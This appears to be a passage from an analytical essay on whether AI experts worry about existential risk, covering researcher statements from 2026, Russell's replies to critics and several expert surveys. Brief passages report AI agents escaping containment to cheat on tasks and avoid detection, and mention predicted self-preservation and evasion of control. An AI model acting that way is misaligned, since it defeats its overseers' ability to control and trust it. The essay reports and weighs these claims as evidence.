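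On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employed by companies that build frontier models, the most capable systems of the time. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explained that the tools would be used to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. A person could sign the statement as a precaution without expecting a catastrophe.

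Individual researchers were blunter that September. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that Hubinger considered the current risks low and that his estimate was for a future without proper safeguards. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible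 loss of control "in the very near term".

Bengio's change of mind most weakens the argument in *Popular Science*. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, a print article from March 2015, he said that people in the field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". By September 2026 he was saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the two joined the scientists' call in October. Readers who followed Sofge's 2015 advice to defer to his four experts would now find that one of them, Bengio, is among the most prominent people warning about AI.

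After these statements, nobody can seriously claim that people worried about AI risk lack expertise. But the signatories chose to sign, and the letters do not show how many of their colleagues declined.

### Nuclear engineers and tribes

Russell answers the charge of Luddism separately, on page 154. He says that a definition of "Luddite" that includes Turing, Wiener, Minsky, Musk and Gates is an odd one, and that one might as well accuse nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs control. ITIF had already conceded that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, so Russell was arguing a point that ITIF did not dispute.

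The comparison answers the charge of hostility well, since an engineer who asks for control rods wants the reactor to work. But it doesn't answer the charge of ignorance, because it assumes what the critics deny. We trust nuclear engineers because we already know they understand reactors, and the critics don't accept that the people worried about AI have any comparable understanding. Nuclear engineers also have accidents to study. Russell acknowledges a similar difference on page 159, where he says nuclear physicists could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI researchers have nothing of the kind.

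The comparison also fitted what people worried about AI were asking for in 2019 better than it fits some later demands. Russell wrote on page 155 that people concerned about badly designed objectives generally avoided proposing limits on research. Someone who wants to slow AI development is trying to hold back a new technology, and so meets ITIF's definition of a Luddite. They may still resemble an engineer who wants a reactor to stay off until its safety systems work. Whether that delay is sensible depends on how dangerous the reactor is, and calling the engineer a Luddite does not help to establish that.

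Russell blames "tribalism in defense of technological progress" for leading intelligent people to make such a poor accusation. He describes the symptoms on page 159: each side distrusts and denigrates the other and refuses to concede any point that might help the other side. In 2016, advisers to the British prime minister, David Cameron, told Russell they feared that the AI debate would go the way of the European dispute over genetically modified crops.

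Russell's diagnosis of tribalism concerns motives, so it is open to the same complaint he makes about the expertise objection. It may explain why people hold a mistaken belief, but only after someone has shown by other means that the belief is mistaken. Russell tries to show this elsewhere in the chapter, but he offers little evidence for the tribalism.

Bengio later provided some evidence for a related motive. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, written to fellow researchers in October 2026, Bengio (2026) admitted to having minimised colleagues' arguments about danger: "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". The motive was a wish to keep doing work that Bengio loved. This is closer to another of Russell's suggestions, that a threat to people's lifelong vocation can lead them to say things they might later regret (p. 146). Bengio's admission is only one researcher's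 account, and it does not show what motivated Etzioni or LeCun.

### The benefits of AI

In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made Etzioni's complaint about the forgotten benefits of AI in stronger terms. He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses for the sick.

In the magazine version, Russell replies that this is "precisely backwards". If AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a reason to develop it, and the danger would never arise. And if people fail to deal with the risks, "there will be no benefits". He again uses nuclear power as his example. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to do so. The net capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl.

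The first point is sound, though it shows only that both sides take the benefits for granted. The second is an overstatement unless the catastrophe is total, because nuclear power stations kept producing electricity after Chernobyl. The example can even be used against Russell. Italy abandoned nuclear power after an accident in Ukraine, not in one of its own reactors, and Atkinson might say that public fear deprived Italy of a useful technology. Russell could reasonably answer that the accident caused the fear, and that earlier warnings about the reactor's design might have prevented both if anyone had acted on them.

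### Which experts should a layperson trust?

Russell answers a claim about AI experts by naming other AI experts, and so accepts his opponents' assumption that building AI is what qualifies a person to judge its dangers. Judging those dangers takes at least three kinds of knowledge. Engineers and researchers know how present systems work. Predicting how fast those systems will improve takes skill in forecasting. Judging whether people could contain a failure takes experience with risk, security and institutions, which many builders of AI lack.

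Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and the skill to apply them to new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and arguments on those questions, even if their own answers are wrong. Bostrom, a philosopher, is an expert on superintelligence at least in the weaker sense. Some AI researchers may not be experts on it even in that sense. Slate Star Codex mentions one who dismissed the risk because "smart computers won't create their own goals", although Bostrom's book discusses at length how dangerous subgoals could arise from the goals people give a machine.

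Goldman lists five things that a novice can consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. Credentials do not help much with AI, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and they disagree about the danger.

An additional expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose you think a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and then learn that an expert believes it. If the expert is four times as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. A second, equally reliable expert who judged independently raises the odds to 16:9, or 64 percent. If the second expert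 merely follows the first, the probability stays at 31 percent, and a thousand more such followers would not change it.

This weakens the evidence on both sides. Sofge's four experts included two founders of one company. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work for a few companies, and some may have signed because colleagues they respect had. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that judging by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general.

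Goldman thinks that experts' past records may be the best guide to which of them to trust. Only an astronomer can work out now that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody there on that day can check. A correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to check it, but we can check smaller predictions. Russell argued that a machine would evade control because control got in the way of its objective, not out of malice. In September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection. That supports Russell's account of how things go wrong. It doesn't show whether people will fail to stop a much more capable system, and the AAAI Fellows who ruled out superintelligence by 2026 also made a correct prediction.

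### From ignorance to self-interest

As more insiders voiced concern about AI risk, some critics stopped calling them ignorant and began to question their motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for instance by imposing costs that only the largest companies can bear. A critic can make this charge and still accept that Amodei understands AI well.

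Goldman accepts interests as legitimate evidence. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Russell had used the same kind of evidence against Kenny in 2017, telling Gizmodo that IBM feared regulation and taxes because it had "staked the company on AI".

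Amodei's self-interest is a reason to read his bill closely, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because a company can profit from rules against a real hazard. The charge of self-interest also fits some people better than others. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue a warning, and Bengio's career gave him many reasons to stay calm in 2015.

In a 2015 comment under his list, Alexander objected that distrusting AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant rules out "ever trusting anyone". One commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then the experts who are calm about AI risk are untrustworthy too, and anyone making the expertise objection has nobody to defer to.

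Some experts disagree with the alarm without making either charge. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. They do not assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

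## What later surveys of AI experts found

Both sides can name experts who agree with them, but a list of names does not show how common a view is among AI researchers. Etzioni's 2016 survey does not show this either, because he asked only about dates. Several later teams asked about danger, and their results depend heavily on how they worded the question.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

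AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series led by Katja Grace. In both the 2016 and summer 2022 surveys, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a much larger round, which ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 15 percent replied, or 2,778 people.

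Grace and colleagues asked nearly all respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. They defined this as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among the same five long-run effects Müller and Bostrom had used. Each respondent also received one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

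| What respondents estimated | Replies | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

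Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so its probability cannot exceed the total probability that AI destroys humanity. Yet the median answer for loss of control was 10 percent, twice the 5 percent median for all routes combined. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who answered at least 10 percent differed by only four points between the two questions, which was enough to double the median. A different random group answered each question, so chance could account for a four-point difference.

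Wording had a far greater effect on the forecasts of when AI would arrive. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and it is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

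In the survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Whether this refutes the claim that experts do not worry depends on whether seeing such a risk counts as worry. Most people would say an engineer was worried if she gave a new bridge a 5 percent chance of collapsing.

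ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results would be out soon. Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, and it still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

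### The critics and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause human extinction.

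Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the first question in the table. The other three do not contain that assumption, and respondents gave more high estimates for those. His broader complaint is harder to answer, since repeatedly mentioning extinction in a questionnaire may make it seem more likely to respondents. However, for half the respondents, Grace and colleagues raised everyday harms such as misinformation before mentioning extinction at all.

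Critics also suspected that people worried about AI had been more likely to reply. Scientific American pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with existential risk. Grace answered in the AI Impacts document that the invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment. This is the strongest part of the reply, because it means campaigners cannot have produced the headline figure.

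The same fact makes the figure less informative. The example printed beside "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who can't remember thinking about the question and types 5 percent is reporting a hunch. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. The format of the answer may matter too. In another study, which Grace discusses, people gave extinction odds almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very rare events and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI result, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5.

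Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, but says their purpose is to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that hunches are enough for that. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the risk negligible, the share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more would drop from 38 to about 6 percent. Even under that absurdly pessimistic assumption about non-response bias, about a thousand published AI researchers would see a serious danger.

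Other surveys found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the 2022 survey's target population took part.

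### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a University College London (UCL) survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The UCL team objects to treating researchers as oracles who can put a probability on extinction, and thinks that asking them for one hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic.

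Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. Another 4.0 percent concerned whether AI will act in line with human values (alignment) and remain under human control.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, drew a bold conclusion from this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But Karanam also admits that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The results also depend on how finely the team divided its topics. Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety add up to 12 percent, which would exceed the share for malicious use, though the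 real total is somewhat lower because one answer could count under as many as three topics. Combining malicious, mistaken and careless use of AI also produces a larger group, with nearly 25 percent of answers mentioning at least one of them.

A bigger difficulty is that a person's top worry reveals very little about their other worries. A researcher might put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 percent and also be sure that AI-made falsehoods are already damaging elections. If Grace asks her for the probability of extinction, she gives the median answer. If the UCL team asks what worries her most, she writes "misinformation" and joins the 97 percent who did not name existential risk. She may also expect AI to cure diseases and so report, without contradicting either answer, that its benefits outweigh its risks.

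Grace and colleagues asked researchers about eleven possible harms, and 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The two surveys largely agree on the order of worries. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public.

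The UCL team also highlighted that 87 percent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) splits this figure into 54 percent who saw more benefits than risks and 33 percent who thought them roughly equal. Researchers who think the risks of such a powerful technology are as large as its benefits are not dismissing those risks. Four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29 percent were in favour. Tech Brew also noted that they answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying.

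### Response rates

AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 percent, against 15 percent for ESPAI, while O'Donovan and colleagues put the UCL rate at 7.6 percent. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, but they count different things. The UCL team invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6 percent) and 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent). The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3 percent).

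Grace's ESPAI survey had a 15 percent response rate, counting everyone who entered any answer. UCL's rate on the same basis was 7.6 percent. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were 14 and 5.3 percent. ESPAI's rates may have been higher because it paid participants and sent many reminders, whereas UCL offered no payment.

A low response rate can bias a survey's results, and the size of the error depends on how much the people who did not respond differ from those who did. Dietterich, for example, did not respond because of his opinion of the subject. In 2024 Grace invited people who did not want to take part to say why. Only twelve did, far too few to measure the problem, and two of them cited their opinions of the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer their survey.

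### Do researchers think the worried are ignorant?

The first premise of the expertise objection, that worried people do not understand AI, has some support among researchers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 of their respondents how much people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely", 44 percent "to a large extent", and 17 percent "not much" or "hardly at all".

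Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. A researcher can find popular fears of robots muddled and still take a better argument seriously. The same survey included such an argument, a summary of Russell's about machines given the wrong objective. Of the respondents, 54 percent called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Even so, 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49 percent in 2016.

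The UCL team found a similar attitude to outsiders. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), its first report on the survey, says that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, attributing public mistrust to a lack of knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues consider that explanation flawed, citing social research on other technologies.

The 2026 paper also reports responses to the claim that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. This survey question comes closer than any other to the assumption that builders of AI should judge its dangers. Researchers in universities, firms and the public sector agreed in statistically similar proportions, but the paper does not give the percentage, so readers cannot tell whether most researchers agreed. Those in firms were more likely than the rest to think that the public worries too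 much.

In a survey published in January 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research, such as the prediction that advanced systems would pursue self-preservation as a step towards other goals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field infers that people who want to explain AI safety to researchers should begin with its basic concepts.

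Field's sample of 111 is too small to represent a discipline from which Grace drew 2,778 replies, and a correlation doesn't establish causation. Learning the arguments may make experts worry, but experts who already worry are also more likely to read them, and someone who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. ESPAI offers only weak support for the idea that learning the arguments causes worry, since respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave extinction estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. Field's result does undermine the idea that an expert's calm must come from having studied the danger.

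### Forecasting panels up to mid-2026

Some researchers compare experts with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues quote figures from a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the various fields covered were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Those questions covered only three years, and accuracy on them may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

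The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a "carefully chosen" panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, including economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. Choosing the experts by hand avoids relying on whoever answers an email, but it means LEAP cannot show what share of all AI researchers hold a view.

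Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, defined as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work they do. Panelists gave that date on the assumption that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Their median estimate of the chance of such agreement was 80 percent, so the two medians together suggest roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), and an even chance only some years later.

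The experts may have underestimated short-term progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey wave was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's estimates of danger depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at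 both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are conditional, so calculating an overall risk from them would require knowing how likely each scenario is. Readers also cannot compare them directly with ESPAI's 5 percent, because the two surveys cover different outcomes. LEAP includes disasters that most of humanity survives, which ESPAI's extinction questions leave out, but it excludes futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. Still, the lower of the two estimates for this century is a 2 percent chance of more than 800 million deaths.

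Panelists thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 35 percent for the median member of the public. On this question the experts were more worried than the public, the opposite of what one would expect from the expertise objection.

A second group of experts gave much more alarming answers about the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and see some of the group's views between rounds. The experts judged that if business went on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, for instance by killing over a million people or costing over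 $100 billion. They judged that five risks would still have more than a 10 percent chance with practical countermeasures.

If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, but it is still hard to reconcile with LEAP. LEAP's median expert thought that if the smaller kind of disaster happened by 2050, there was a 25 percent chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62 percent chance of its happening by 2050, that suggests only about a 15 percent chance by 2031. Part of the explanation is that the two groups were counting different things. The Delphi risks included inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, and a slow loss of jobs could cost $100 billion without any single event that would count in LEAP. Participants who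 see one another's answers also tend to converge, so the 272 similar opinions at the end are not independent.

Despite their fears, 57.5 percent of the LEAP panel's experts in Wave 8 expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. In the wave after the one on catastrophes, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists forecast what people might gain from rapid progress, including over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate and ten more years of life expectancy.
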